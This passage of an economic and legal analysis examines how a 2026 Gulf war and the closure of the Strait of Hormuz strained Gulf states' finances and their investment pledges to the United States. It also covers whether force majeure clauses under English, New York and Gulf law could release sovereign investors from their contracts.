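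Purchases would not close the gap for Saudi Arabia either. Callen assumed that American exports to the kingdom would grow by 10 percent a year, which he considered optimistic, and found that they would total $125 billion over four years. The other $475 billion would have to be investment. If Saudi Arabia raised all of it by moving existing foreign assets, more than 80 percent of those assets would be in the United States. The later target of $1 trillion would be even harder to meet. Callen (2025) noted in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective* that this is about two-thirds of all Saudi foreign assets.

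American records show that the Gulf states invested little new money in the United States in the year before the war. From the end of January 2025 to the end of February 2026, the value of American financial assets held by Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE rose by $114 billion. Callen found in *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship* that the whole increase came from rising prices, and that the three countries together sold slightly more than they bought. New direct investment from the GCC, which gives an investor lasting control of a business, was also small in 2025.

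These records miss purchases made through companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and Luxembourg, so Callen thinks they may understate the GCC's American holdings by more than $400 billion. The monthly figures also exclude Qatar. Still, the figures are compatible with a record year for deals, because a fund can pay for a new stake by selling another asset. If Mubadala sold $1 billion of American shares and put the money into an American AI company, the United States would gain no foreign capital, but the AI company would have $1 billion more to spend.

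### The share that was new money

The surpluses give a rough estimate of how much of the promised money the war could take away. The UAE and Qatar had a combined surplus of about $100 billion a year, using the higher figure for the UAE, and Saudi Arabia had none. Even if the whole surplus had gone to the United States, it would have covered about a quarter of the $410 billion a year that the three countries had promised.

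The United States received 47 percent of all investment by state-owned investors in 2025, according to Global SWF. The same share of the two surpluses would provide about $47 billion a year in new money. The same share of the $119 billion that the seven funds invested would be $56 billion, though some of the $119 billion came from borrowing or selling other assets. By either estimate, the new money would be around an eighth of the pledges.

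The estimate is rough, partly because the 47 percent is a worldwide average. Patterson believes that most of the Gulf funds' 2025 investment went to the United States, which would raise the second figure. A lower Emirati surplus, or a larger flow into central-bank reserves, would reduce the first figure. Saudi Arabia could also fund investments such as data centres by borrowing instead of using oil revenue, though the war could make borrowing harder. But no reasonable adjustment brings the total near $410 billion. Most of the headline sum consisted of purchases, existing assets that would have to be moved, other investors' money, and promises with no identified source of funds.

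The national totals are a poor guide to the risk to AI companies, because the AI investments named in the official lists, such as DataVolt's $20 billion and ADQ's $25 billion for power and data centres, were a small part of the pledges. A fund could keep these investments and cut something else, or drop them while its government still met its overall target by buying aircraft and arms.

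## How the war cut Gulf income and raised spending

The price of oil rose by more than 60 percent in the first month of the war. This helped only the exporters that could get their oil to buyers, and even they had new expenses.

### Why high prices did not make up for lost exports

An exporter's oil revenue is the price multiplied by the volume it ships. A state that sells 3 million barrels a day at $70 earns $210 million a day. If the price rises to $100, it must still ship 2.1 million barrels a day, or 70 percent of its former volume, to earn as much. At $118, the price at the end of March, it would need to ship 59 percent.

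The price peak was also short. The price of oil almost doubled in the early months of the war and then settled at 20 to 40 percent above its pre-war level, according to the IMF forecasts reported in IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). At those prices, an exporter needs to sell 71 to 83 percent of its pre-war volume to match its pre-war oil revenue.

Some cargoes sold for more than these prices. On the second weekend of April, oil for immediate delivery sold for well over $130 a barrel, while Brent for delivery in May or June cost around $100, as Setser noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. A seller with a loaded tanker outside the strait could collect the higher price.

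Oil prices were high largely because Gulf oil was missing from the market, so they tend to fall as it returns. A Gulf state gains most when it can export and its neighbours can't. Saudi Arabia came closest to this in the spring.

Oil left in the ground can still be sold later, so a long closure reduces an oil state's cash more than its wealth. But governments need cash to pay salaries and contractors.

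### Which states could ship

Exporters that lose their shipping route soon have to cut production because their storage tanks fill up. By mid-April, strikes and precautionary shutdowns had reduced output by an estimated 13 million barrels a day, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026).

Saudi Arabia had the best alternative export route. Its pipeline to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, can carry about 7 million barrels a day, roughly what the kingdom normally exports. The pipeline kept most of the trade going, though April exports were still below their January and February levels. The Emirati pipeline to Fujairah can carry only about 1.5 million to 1.8 million barrels a day. Setser described the UAE's volumes as "way down" and found that Kuwait and Qatar were hardly exporting anything.

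The strait remained largely closed to Gulf oil until the end of August. Traffic then increased sharply, according to IMF data reported by Gulam (2026) in *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction*. Gulf crude exports averaged 16.7 million barrels a day in September, 88 percent of the pre-war level, before falling to 13.4 million by the end of the month. Much of the increase came from ships returning to the strait from the Red Sea route. This change helped Kuwait most, and came just as attacks were closing the Red Sea route to Saudi Arabia.

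By the end of September, the region's combined daily income from crude had probably recovered. The IMF's percentages imply pre-war exports of about 19 million barrels a day, worth $1.3 billion at $70 a barrel. The 13.4 million barrels a day exported at the end of September would have earned about $1.4 billion at $107 a barrel, the price reached earlier that month. But this did not make up for six months of lost sales, and there were large differences between countries.

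As a simplified example, suppose a state with no other export route sells its normal volume of oil at $70 a barrel in January and February, the closure stops all its sales from March to August, and it sells 90 percent of its normal volume at $96 from September to December. Its oil income for the year would be about 58 percent of what it would earn in 12 normal months at $70.

The recovery continued in the autumn, partly because tankers switched off their tracking signals to cross the strait unseen. In October the OPEC+ group of oil producers pumped 97 percent as much crude as in February, according to the Reuters report in gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of the Gulf's recovery because OPEC+ includes Russia and other countries that export by different routes. The 3 percent shortfall is about 1.3 million barrels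 a day, and the Gulf states' own shortfall could be larger if other members raised their output.

By 19 November the world market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas since the war began, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The oil loss averaged more than 10 million barrels a day. At the pre-war price of about $70 a barrel, the lost oil would have been worth nearly $200 billion, though some of it was Iraqi or Iranian.

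### Gas, tourism and aviation

Most of the missing gas was probably Qatari. Qatar sells its gas mainly as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid and shipped on special tankers. It halted production at Ras Laffan early in the war and notified customers of force majeure on deliveries.

Ras Laffan will recover more slowly than an oilfield that has stopped pumping. The World Bank warned in the spring that restarting LNG operations could take weeks or months even under better conditions, and that fully repairing the damaged 17 percent of export capacity would take years. Qatar also postponed its LNG expansion to 2027. LNG plants normally run near full capacity and have little room to make up lost sales later, so more of Qatar's loss is permanent.

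The war also hurt businesses that governments had built up to reduce their dependence on oil and gas. Qatar Airways suspended operations, and the conflict disrupted air and sea freight, according to the consultancy KPMG's *Beyond Recovery* (2026). Patterson found in the spring that tourism and international business across the region had largely paused. Airlines can't later recover the income lost on unsold seats.

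The damage outside energy was smaller than those disruptions suggest. Qatar's non-energy economy grew by about 3 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar's 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, non-oil activity was 1.8 percent higher over the first three quarters than a year before, while oil activity fell by 14.6 percent, according to official estimates reported in 刘's *沙特2027年预算出炉* (2026). Other parts of these economies more than made up for losses in hotels and aviation. The UAE may have fared worse because it depends more on visitors and air travel.

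### Defence and repairs

Gulf governments had to replace the missiles they fired at incoming drones and prepare for further attacks. Saudi Arabia's military budget gives some idea of the cost, though it covers much more than air defence. The finance minister put military spending at about 263 billion riyals ($70 billion) for 2027, some 9 billion more than the kingdom expected to spend in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Total government spending is due to fall by about 3 percent over the same period, so defence will take a larger share of the budget.

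In mid-April the research company Rystad Energy estimated that repairs to the region's energy infrastructure would cost more than $25 billion, according to Patterson. That is about a fifth of what seven large Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025. State companies will spread the work over several years, so the cost in any one year should be much smaller.

The April estimate is probably too low by now because it covered only energy sites and the fighting continued for months afterwards. Attacks on the Saudi pipeline followed in September, and on 24 November the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis reported an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial centre.

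Attacks can also raise costs by scaring away foreign staff and investors. In October the US State Department ordered some diplomats and family members to leave Saudi Arabia after Houthi missile strikes, according to Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026). Jihad Azour, the IMF's regional director, still thought the attacks had done only limited damage to the Saudi economy, citing strong domestic demand and a robust public sector.

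### How the growth forecasts changed

In the spring many forecasters expected the strait to reopen soon. In April the IMF still forecast that the GCC economies would grow by 2.0 percent in 2026, down from 4.3 percent before the war, according to EnterpriseAM. By October it expected them to shrink by 4.8 percent (Nagraj 2026, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*).

| Country | IMF forecast for 2026, April | IMF forecast for 2026, October | Later estimate for 2026, November | IMF forecast for 2027, October |
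|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | moderate contraction | −16.7% | none | +17.1% |
| Qatar | −8.6% | −15.6% | −14.5% (IMF) | +18.8% |
| UAE | over +3% | −3.9% | none | +7.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | over +3% | −3.3% | −2.1% (Saudi government) | +7.9% |

The IMF's April forecast for Qatar proved far too optimistic. That month KPMG warned that Qatar's economy could shrink by 14 percent if the conflict lasted through April, a figure close to the IMF's November estimate. The worst may have passed, as Arab News reported that Qatar's output was 15.7 percent lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 11.8 percent lower in the third.

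Kuwait has also begun to recover. Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026) reports that the National Bank of Kuwait found in November that several indicators were back at or near their pre-war levels. But a fall of 16.7 percent followed by a rise of 17.1 percent would leave the economy about 2.5 percent smaller in 2027 than in 2025, because the rise starts from a lower base. The other three economies would be slightly larger in 2027 than in 2025.

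The IMF's October forecasts for 2027 all assume that the conflict eases early that year and trade gradually returns to normal. That assumption looks optimistic because attacks on tankers were continuing in early December, although exports have recovered without a peace agreement.

These forecasts are for real GDP, which measures how much a country produces, adjusted for price changes. They do not directly measure government income. A country that exports 15 percent less oil at a 37 percent higher price records a fall in real oil output but earns about 16 percent more from its oil exports.

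### The effect on government budgets

In Saudi Arabia, higher oil prices seem to have made up for the lost volume, at least in the government's accounts. The government expects revenue of 1.191 trillion riyals (about $318 billion) in 2026, compared with the 1.147 trillion assumed in the budget it approved in December 2025, before the war.

Saudi Arabia's deficit grew because spending rose much faster than revenue. The government originally budgeted for spending of 1.313 trillion riyals and a deficit of 165 billion. By November it expected to spend 1.436 trillion and run a deficit of 245 billion, about $65 billion or 4.9 percent of GDP, Xinhua reported. The war contributed to the extra spending, but the kingdom had also exceeded its budgets in earlier years, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the war.

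For 2027 the Saudi government plans a smaller deficit of about $51 billion, or 3.6 percent of GDP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*. The cost of financing its debt is due to rise by 31 percent. Cuts to utility subsidies will offset that increase, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). These figures exclude most of what PIF spends on its own projects, so the kingdom's total financing need is larger than the deficit.

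Kuwait already had a deficit of $23.09 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, which included only one month of fighting, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*. Revenue was 9.7 percent below forecast, a shortfall of less than $6 billion, so most of the deficit would have existed even if revenue had met the forecast. The next fiscal year's deficit will be larger unless Kuwait cuts spending or keeps selling large volumes of oil at high prices, because the year began with five months of almost no oil exports.

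Qatar entered the war in a stronger position. In February, IMF staff expected its budget and current-account surpluses to continue. In the spring, the credit-rating agency Fitch warned that lost LNG exports would probably widen the 2026 budget deficit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fitch Affirms ‘AA’ Credit Rating for Qatar*. Fitch expected Qatar to return to a surplus of 4.1 percent of GDP in 2027 as LNG production increased. The long closure and the damage at Ras Laffan have made that forecast harder to meet.

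Fitch also estimated that the Qatari state's net foreign assets were worth 227 percent of GDP in 2025, Gulf Times reported. It expected the government to borrow and draw on its bank deposits first, but thought Qatar might use some of QIA's assets if the strait stayed closed for much longer. The strait stayed largely closed until the end of August, so Qatar came close to or reached the point at which Fitch thought it might need the fund's help.

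The UAE had a large external surplus before the war and kept part of its oil trade. In the spring, Patterson expected the war to reduce the Emirati budget surplus and worsen the deficits in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The IMF has since changed its forecast for the UAE from growth to recession, so the budget surplus has probably shrunk more than she expected.

### The UAE's exit from OPEC

The UAE also left the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 2026. OPEC's members agree on quotas that limit their production to support the oil price. The UAE had long wanted a higher quota because it had invested heavily in new capacity. Before the war, ADNOC said it could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, while the country's quota was about 3.4 million.

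If the UAE sold the whole difference, it would earn about $37 billion a year at $70 a barrel. This is an upper limit, because the UAE was probably already producing somewhat more than its quota. The sum would still be significant for a country that had promised to invest an average of $140 billion a year in the United States.

The exit allowed the UAE to pump more oil, but this could add little while the strait was closed because the UAE could not ship even its existing production through Fujairah. The extra capacity becomes valuable only when tankers can pass through the strait regularly, or if the UAE builds more pipelines.

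By then oil may be cheaper. The IEA expects world supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, gCaptain reported. More Emirati oil would push the price down further. That would hurt Saudi Arabia in particular, because it needs $90 a barrel to balance its foreign payments.

### Which states face the most pressure to use their funds

Kuwait probably faces the most pressure. It had no route around the strait, its economy is shrinking the most, and its last reported deficit equaled more than 40 percent of government revenue, compared with about 21 percent for Saudi Arabia's 2026 deficit. Kuwait can afford to draw on its fund, whose assets of over $1 trillion are more than 40 times its last reported deficit. But the government is less able than the others to wait for conditions to improve without using savings or borrowing.

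Qatar is a close second, and could move ahead of Kuwait if repairs at Ras Laffan take longer than expected. It lost almost all its main export for months and will be without part of its LNG capacity for years. Its large foreign assets and pre-war surpluses give it more time. The pressure is more likely to slow QIA's new investments than to force quick sales of large holdings.

Saudi Arabia ranks third for pressure caused by the war, although its deficit is the largest in dollars. It kept exporting, and its revenue exceeded the original budget, but it was already short of money for foreign investment before February. A long closure of the Red Sea route, or a fall in the oil price after peace, could quickly move it up the ranking.

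The UAE is under the least financial pressure, even though Iran fired more drones and missiles at it than at any other Gulf state. It had the largest pre-war surplus of the four, an export route outside the strait and about $1.7 trillion in Abu Dhabi's main funds. The American AI companies that depend on Abu Dhabi's MGX and Mubadala are therefore backed by the state best able to keep paying.

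## Whether force majeure can release a Gulf investor from a contract

In March an official told the Financial Times that Gulf governments were checking whether force majeure clauses could apply to their contracts. A gas exporter with a damaged plant would have a far stronger claim under such a clause than an investor that owes money and has assets to sell. Abu Dhabi's funds are wealthy enough to keep paying, which would weaken any legal excuse for stopping.

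### The steps of the test

Force majeure has no single worldwide definition. The law firm Withers, in *Force majeure and the Iran conflict* (2026), says it depends mainly on the wording of the contract. The governing law also matters, and the parties usually choose it when they sign. A Saudi fund that buys a stake in an American company may well sign under New York law, and the Saudi civil code would then probably not help it.

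A party that wants relief generally has to get through five steps:

1. **The clause covers the event.** Many clauses list war, blockade or government action, but some are narrower than they look. In Omani contracts for privately built power and water plants, the clause that shifts the risk of war to the buyer applies only to hostilities in Oman.
2. **The event was outside the party's control.**
3. **The event prevented the party from doing what it had promised.** Higher costs or lower profits are usually not enough.
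4. **The party could not reasonably have avoided the effects.** An exporter may have to show that it had no other port, route or supplier.
5. **The party gave notice in time.** In the same type of plant contract, the deadline is ten days in Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, and a party that misses it loses all relief. Qatar allows seven business days, and a late notice there costs the party only the relief for the period before it.

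The Omani example and the deadlines come from Bracewell's *Force Majeure!* (2026), a guide for developers. The deadlines suggest a mundane reason for the reviews in early March. A ten-day deadline counted from the start of the war ended on 10 March, so any government or state company with similar contracts had to check them almost immediately.

A party that meets every requirement may still get little relief. Many clauses only suspend an obligation while the event lasts, and some allow termination after a further 30, 60 or 90 days. Withers also notes that many clauses do not excuse payments already due, and that some do not excuse any payments.

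### English and New York law

The leading English example for a buyer short of money is the High Court's *Tandrin Aviation Holdings Limited v Aero Toy Store LLC* (2010). In 2008 Aero Toy Store agreed to buy a new business jet from Tandrin for $31.75 million and paid a $3 million deposit. It refused to take delivery in January 2009, arguing that the collapse of the world's financial markets was force majeure. The contract's force majeure clause listed events including war, riots, fires and strikes, and ended with "any other cause beyond Seller's reasonable control".

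The judge, Mr Justice Hamblen, thought the argument too weak to need a full trial. Nothing on the list concerned markets or finance, and the closing phrase protected only the seller. He also relied on cases going back to the First World War in which English courts had refused to treat lack of money or higher costs as force majeure, and he found no reported English case that had accepted either. Aero Toy Store lost its deposit, and Tandrin resold the jet for $24 million.

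Aero Toy Store did not appear at the hearing, so the judge heard only Tandrin's lawyers. His decision is still hard to dismiss because he cited older cases. Under those cases, a force majeure clause could cover financial trouble if it did so plainly, and a large investor could try to negotiate one.

A Gulf fund would have an advantage over Aero Toy Store because most force majeure clauses list war, but it would still have to show that the war prevented it from paying. A fund that still owns shares and bonds would probably fail to show this, even if its government has lost oil income. The English doctrine of frustration, which can end a contract that has no force majeure clause, would not help either, because it requires a change in the nature of what a party must do, and greater expense does not count.

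New York courts are at least as strict. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), a company had leased an empty supermarket and turned it into a roller-skating rink. The lease required at least $1 million of liability insurance. During an insurance crisis in 1986, the company said that no insurer would cover a skating rink for more than half that amount. The New York Court of Appeals ruled against it because the force majeure clause did not mention insurance. The court held that general words at the end of such a clause cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The company lost its lease even though it said it could not buy the required policy at any price, so an investor that could pay by selling assets has a much weaker excuse.

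Withers cites *Urban Archaeology Ltd. v 207 E. 57th St. LLC*, a 2009 decision of the New York Appellate Division, as authority that a clause covering "any cause whatsoever" does not cover financial hardship. The decision proves less than that, because the clause expressly excluded financial hardship and the court only had to apply the wording. Better support comes from a federal court in New York, which ruled the same year that financial difficulty does not in itself make performance impossible.

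### The Gulf civil codes

The civil codes of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar provide for force majeure, so a party can rely on it even when the contract has no force majeure clause. Their hardship rules also let a court adjust a contract that has become ruinously costly but not impossible to perform.

| Country | Current law | If performance is impossible | If performance is ruinously costly |
|---|---|---|---|
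| Saudi Arabia | Civil Transactions Law, in force since December 2023 | The obligation ends (Articles 110 and 294) | The parties renegotiate; if they fail, a court may reduce the obligation (Article 97) |
| UAE | New Civil Transactions Law, in force since 1 June 2026 | The obligation ends (Article 236) | A court may reduce the obligation or end the contract (Article 224) |
| Qatar | Civil Code of 2004 | The obligation may end (Article 188) | A court may reduce the obligation (Article 171) |

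The UAE replaced its civil code three months after the March reports. Under the 1985 law, a court could only reduce a burdensome obligation, but the new law also allows it to end the contract, as Randeniya, Bandara and colleagues (2026) explain in *The New UAE Civil Code*. If an obligation under a continuing contract is temporarily impossible, either party can now ask to change the contract. Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026) points out that impossibility remains a strict test, which few parties met during the war because most faced delays and rising prices.

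Impossibility is especially hard to prove for a duty to pay money. Under Saudi law, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Force Majeure Does Not Cancel Debt* (2026), a debtor that loses one source of cash has to find another, because money from any source can settle a debt. In the firm's example, a manufacturer buys equipment with 50 million riyals of Islamic financing and still owes the full sum plus the financier's profit after military operations destroy its factory. The firm knew of no published Saudi ruling that applied force majeure to a financing contract, so it based its view on the text of the code. Its example is about borrowing, but an investor that has agreed to buy shares also owes a sum of money.

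The main exception is a breakdown of the payment system or a legal ban on sending money abroad. Even then, the debtor still owes the money and is excused only from penalties for paying late. A state fund's reliance on a ban could be challenged because its owner would have imposed it, but English law does not automatically rule out the excuse. In *Czarnikow v Rolimpex* (1978), the House of Lords allowed a Polish state company to rely on its own government's ban on sugar exports because the company was sufficiently separate from the state. A fund chaired by a crown prince would find that separation harder to prove.

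Hardship looks more promising than force majeure for a Gulf investor, since the Saudi and Emirati hardship rules apply even if the contract excludes them. But the investor would need a contract under Gulf law and would have to show that payment threatened it with severe loss, which is difficult for a fund with hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also have to keep paying while it renegotiated, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Regional Conflict and Contractual Performance* (2026).

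Under Saudi law, both force majeure and hardship require an event that the parties could not have foreseen when they signed. Israel and Iran had already fought a 12-day war in June 2025, and Al Tamimi & Company expects parties that signed after it to have trouble arguing that the larger war in 2026 was unforeseeable. Companies that signed agreements in Washington in November 2025 would face this problem if Saudi law governs their agreements.

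The UAE's civil code may not govern an Emirati contract, because two financial districts have their own commercial law, as Daou and Mirza (2026) describe in *Force Majeure And Contractual Obligations In The Gulf*. Abu Dhabi's district applies English law. Dubai's has a statutory force majeure rule, but the rule does not excuse payments unless the contract provides for that.

### Qatar's gas notice

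The force majeure notice that the state company QatarEnergy sent its gas customers in early March is an example of a strong claim. Reuters reported that it followed a drone strike that halted production at the country's main gas plant. The notice went to several buyers in Asia and Europe, according to The New Arab's *'Force majeure' at Gulf energy facilities shakes global markets* (2026).

An armed attack is the kind of event force majeure clauses usually list. QatarEnergy did not control it, could not deliver gas it was not producing, and told buyers within days. The attack led directly to the missed cargoes, though a buyer could still argue about how long the plant had to stay shut or whether the company shared out its remaining gas fairly.

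Suppose QIA had owed $500 million for American shares in the same week. The drone did not damage the fund's portfolio or stop its banks from sending money. The state would earn less from gas in future, but QIA already had more than $500 billion and could have sold assets or borrowed. If it had not paid, the immediate cause would have been a decision to keep the money for another use.

Courts can reject a force majeure defence even when a buyer cannot reach its money. Gardiner Roberts' *Court rejects force majeure and frustration defences following aborted transaction* describes a Canadian case about a woman who agreed to buy a property and planned to use an inheritance of about $566,000 held in an Afghan bank. Afghanistan's banking system stopped working when the Taliban took power, but the court still rejected her defence.

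The funds' own spending would also count against them, because a fund could hardly claim that the war prevented it from paying one seller while it was buying from others. QIA was still spending in October while the war cut state revenue (Warner and Martin, 2026, *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*).

Most of the companies that invoked force majeure in the spring had physical goods to deliver. Kuwait and Bahrain also declared force majeure on energy sales, according to Alhurra's *Gulf Economies*. Khaleej Times' *Iran conflict triggers force majeure wave across GCC* (2026) describes declarations by companies ranging from state oil producers to private fuel suppliers. The official who spoke to the Financial Times may have been thinking partly of such contracts. Domestic construction contracts would be another natural candidate. A Saudi court once excused a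 contractor from penalties for late work because of the Gulf War, according to Pinsent Masons' *Middle East conflict will not necessarily trigger force majeure in Saudi contracts*.

### Which promises are easiest to leave

The table ranks six kinds of promise from easiest to hardest to withdraw from. The ranking is based on typical terms, so a promise could rank higher or lower under an individual contract.

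| Promise | What binds the investor | Use of force majeure | Most practical way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pledge | Usually nothing a court can enforce | Unnecessary | Let it lapse or spread it over more years |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually only side terms, such as confidentiality | Rarely needed | Do not sign the final contract |
| Sponsorship | Fixed payments for a set period | Possible if the event cannot take place | Let the contract expire |
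| Joint venture | Payments in stages, often tied to progress | Possible for building work, unlikely for cash | Slow the project or accept a smaller share |
| Private fund subscription | Capital calls over several years | Very unlikely | Sell the stake |
| Signed share purchase | The full price on the closing date | Very unlikely | Renegotiate, or leave if a condition of the deal fails |

A government can drop a pledge without invoking force majeure. The investor most needs an excuse under the two kinds of contract at the bottom, but these consist almost entirely of a duty to pay, the duty courts are least willing to excuse.

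A sponsorship is easier to leave than the other contracts because it expires and seldom involves sums that matter to a large fund. Qatar Airways could let its Formula 1 deal run out after 2027. The airline might be excused from some payments before then if a war forced organisers to cancel races, but a fall in its ticket sales would probably not excuse it.

A joint venture gives an investor more flexibility than a share purchase. If the second payment for a data centre falls due when the first building is finished, for example, a delay in construction also delays the payment. An investor that refuses to pay at all usually has to accept a smaller share of the venture.

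A share purchase is the hardest contract to get out of because the seller can sue for the price or for its losses. The buyer's best chance to withdraw is before the deal closes, since many purchases depend on approval from regulators or shareholders. If that approval does not come, the buyer can often withdraw without breaking the contract.

This ranking covers only legal consequences. The UAE could abandon its $1.4 trillion pledge without facing a lawsuit, but doing so would damage its relations with Washington far more than quietly selling a fund stake would.

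### A missed capital call

Much Gulf money reaches American infrastructure through private funds, which collect it in capital calls. Suppose a Gulf investor has committed $1 billion to a US data-centre fund and paid in $400 million. The manager then calls another $150 million, and the investor misses the deadline.

A fund contract is unlikely to excuse a Gulf investor from paying. Cadwalader (2026), a law firm that advises lenders to investment funds, reported in April that fund agreements and investors' side letters do not typically include force majeure rights over capital calls. The few that do usually only give the investor more time to pay.

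Fund agreements commonly allow the manager to penalize an investor who misses a capital call by charging interest, taking away part of the investor's stake or forcing a sale. Delaware law, which governs many American funds, expressly permits such penalties. Actual terms vary widely, but the figures below assume that the $400 million stake is still worth what the investor paid, that the penalty is half the stake, that a loan costs 6 percent a year, and that a buyer would want a 15 percent discount.

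| Choice | Cost | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Default | $200 million | A stake worth $200 million, and possibly still liable for the missed call |
| Borrow $150 million for two years | $18 million in interest | A stake worth $550 million, a debt of $150 million and $450 million still to pay in |
| Sell the stake | $60 million | $340 million in cash, and the buyer takes on the remaining $600 million |

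Default is by far the worst choice. Selling the stake would cost as much only if the buyer demanded a 50 percent discount. Borrowing the outstanding $600 million for two years would cost $200 million in interest only at a rate of almost 17 percent a year, and Gulf states borrow at much lower rates. A loan does not reduce what the investor has promised to pay, so a government that needs to spend less for many years would prefer the sale, if the manager approves the buyer.

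A fall in the value of data centres could make default sensible. If the investor expected the remaining $600 million to lose more than a third of its value, it might prefer to give up $200 million of its stake rather than pay, as long as the default released it from later calls. If the existing stake had already fallen to $300 million, the penalty would be $150 million, and an expected loss of a quarter would be enough. A Gulf investor is therefore more likely to default because it has lost confidence in AI than because the war has left it short of cash.

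A default would also affect the fund's borrowing. Banks lend to private funds against the money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and Cadwalader explains that a lender can stop counting an investor that misses a call. If all the investors together still owed this fund $6 billion, excluding the Gulf investor's $600 million would cut the amount the bank lends against by a tenth. The fund might then have to repay some of the loan immediately. For the same reason, loan agreements usually forbid the manager to excuse an investor or postpone its payment without the bank's consent, so a manager who is willing to grant a delay cannot always do so.

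Few funds depend heavily on investors linked to the Middle East. Those investors accounted for 6.7 percent of unpaid commitments across 254 loan facilities that Fitch covers, according to figures that Cadwalader cites. Fitch found a much higher share in a small number of facilities. The figures leave out direct share purchases, which are how MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI.

### Why renegotiation is more likely

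No public report shows a Gulf investor invoking force majeure on an overseas investment in 2026. An investor could have tried without the public learning of it, because investment contracts are private and parties often settle disputes in confidential arbitration. A large default would be harder to hide, since the other party would have to find the money elsewhere.

A force majeure clause would usually give an investor a delay, which the investor can often get by asking. A company that expects to need Gulf money again has good reason to accept a later date, a smaller first payment or a new co-investor. Sending a formal notice is riskier. Al Tamimi & Company warns that the investor may be in breach if its claim of impossibility turns out to be unfounded. The notice would also suggest to lenders that a rich state was short of cash. Cadwalader expects that missing even one capital call would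 seriously damage a sovereign investor's reputation across the market.

The planned merger of the media companies Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery shows how an investor might stall instead of invoking force majeure. Saudi, Qatari and Emirati state investors had promised $24 billion towards the deal, which the companies announced the day before the war. In the spring, an anonymous industry source told Drop Site News that QIA was reconsidering its part but would stay in if Saudi Arabia did. Otherwise, the source expected Qatar to "delay, delay, delay" while insisting that it remained committed, according to *Gulf Funds Are Recalibrating American Investments*. The source mentioned force majeure only as one of many possible excuses if the war went on. A second source, a Qatari, thought the deal was very likely to go through. The article wrongly states that the Financial Times had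 named all four Gulf states, so its account needs some caution.

At a conference in California in early May, fund managers worried about delays repeatedly asked Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private-equity portfolio, whether the money would keep coming. She told them "the strategy does not change", according to Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms' Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). Her answer did not rule out slower payments, and a Gulf fund that wanted to pay more slowly would have had no reason to mention force majeure.

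## How a Gulf state can raise cash without breaking a contract

A Gulf government can raise cash without breaking its contracts in several ways, some far cheaper than others. The table lists them in the order a finance ministry would probably use them, with the rough cost of raising $10 billion. The costs are based on deposits earning 4 percent a year, the government selling bonds at 4.2 percent, and buyers of private stakes wanting a 15 percent discount.

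| Source of cash | Time needed | Rough cost of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, dividends and interest | Days | $400 million a year in lost interest |
| Government bonds | Days to weeks | $420 million a year in interest |
| Loans secured on shares or bonds | Days to weeks | $400 million to $550 million a year in interest |
| Sale of Treasuries and listed shares | Days, or weeks for a large stake | Up to $200 million in dealing costs and lower prices, plus lost future returns |
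| Second-hand sale of private stakes | Several months | About $1.8 billion in discounts, plus lost future returns |
| Delay of new commitments | Immediate, but the savings build up over the year | Lost returns on the missed deals |

Deposits are the first source of cash because a ministry can spend them without finding a lender or a buyer. But it cannot safely spend all the dollars held by its central bank. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar fix their currencies to the dollar, and their central banks need reserves to defend the exchange rate.

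Even a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in savings can gain by borrowing instead of selling investments. If its fund earns 7 percent a year, keeping $10 billion invested and borrowing that amount at 4.2 percent leaves the state $280 million a year better off. If the investments lose money, the state bears the losses and still owes the debt. A loan secured on shares carries a further risk, because the lender can demand more collateral when the shares fall.

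Selling Treasuries is quick and cheap. Saudi and Emirati holdings fell by a combined $13.3 billion in September 2026, to $244 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026). Saudi holdings fell by 3.8 percent and Emirati holdings by 6.9 percent, compared with about 0.8 percent for all foreign holdings, so lower bond prices probably explain little of the drop. Both countries still held more than they had a year earlier, and if they were selling Treasuries to pay for the war, they had started late and sold little.

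### Why delay is cheaper than selling private stakes

Suppose a fund has $60 billion in private companies and buildings and $10 billion in cash set aside for new deals, and its government asks for $10 billion. If the fund hands over the cash and postpones the deals, it keeps its $60 billion of private assets. If it goes ahead with the deals, it has to sell old stakes worth about $11.8 billion to raise the $10 billion, which leaves it with $58.2 billion in old and new investments, $1.8 billion less than if it had postponed. Selling makes sense only if the new investments would outperform the old ones by more than 17 percent in total, which is possible for a stake in a fast-growing AI company but hard for most deals to achieve.

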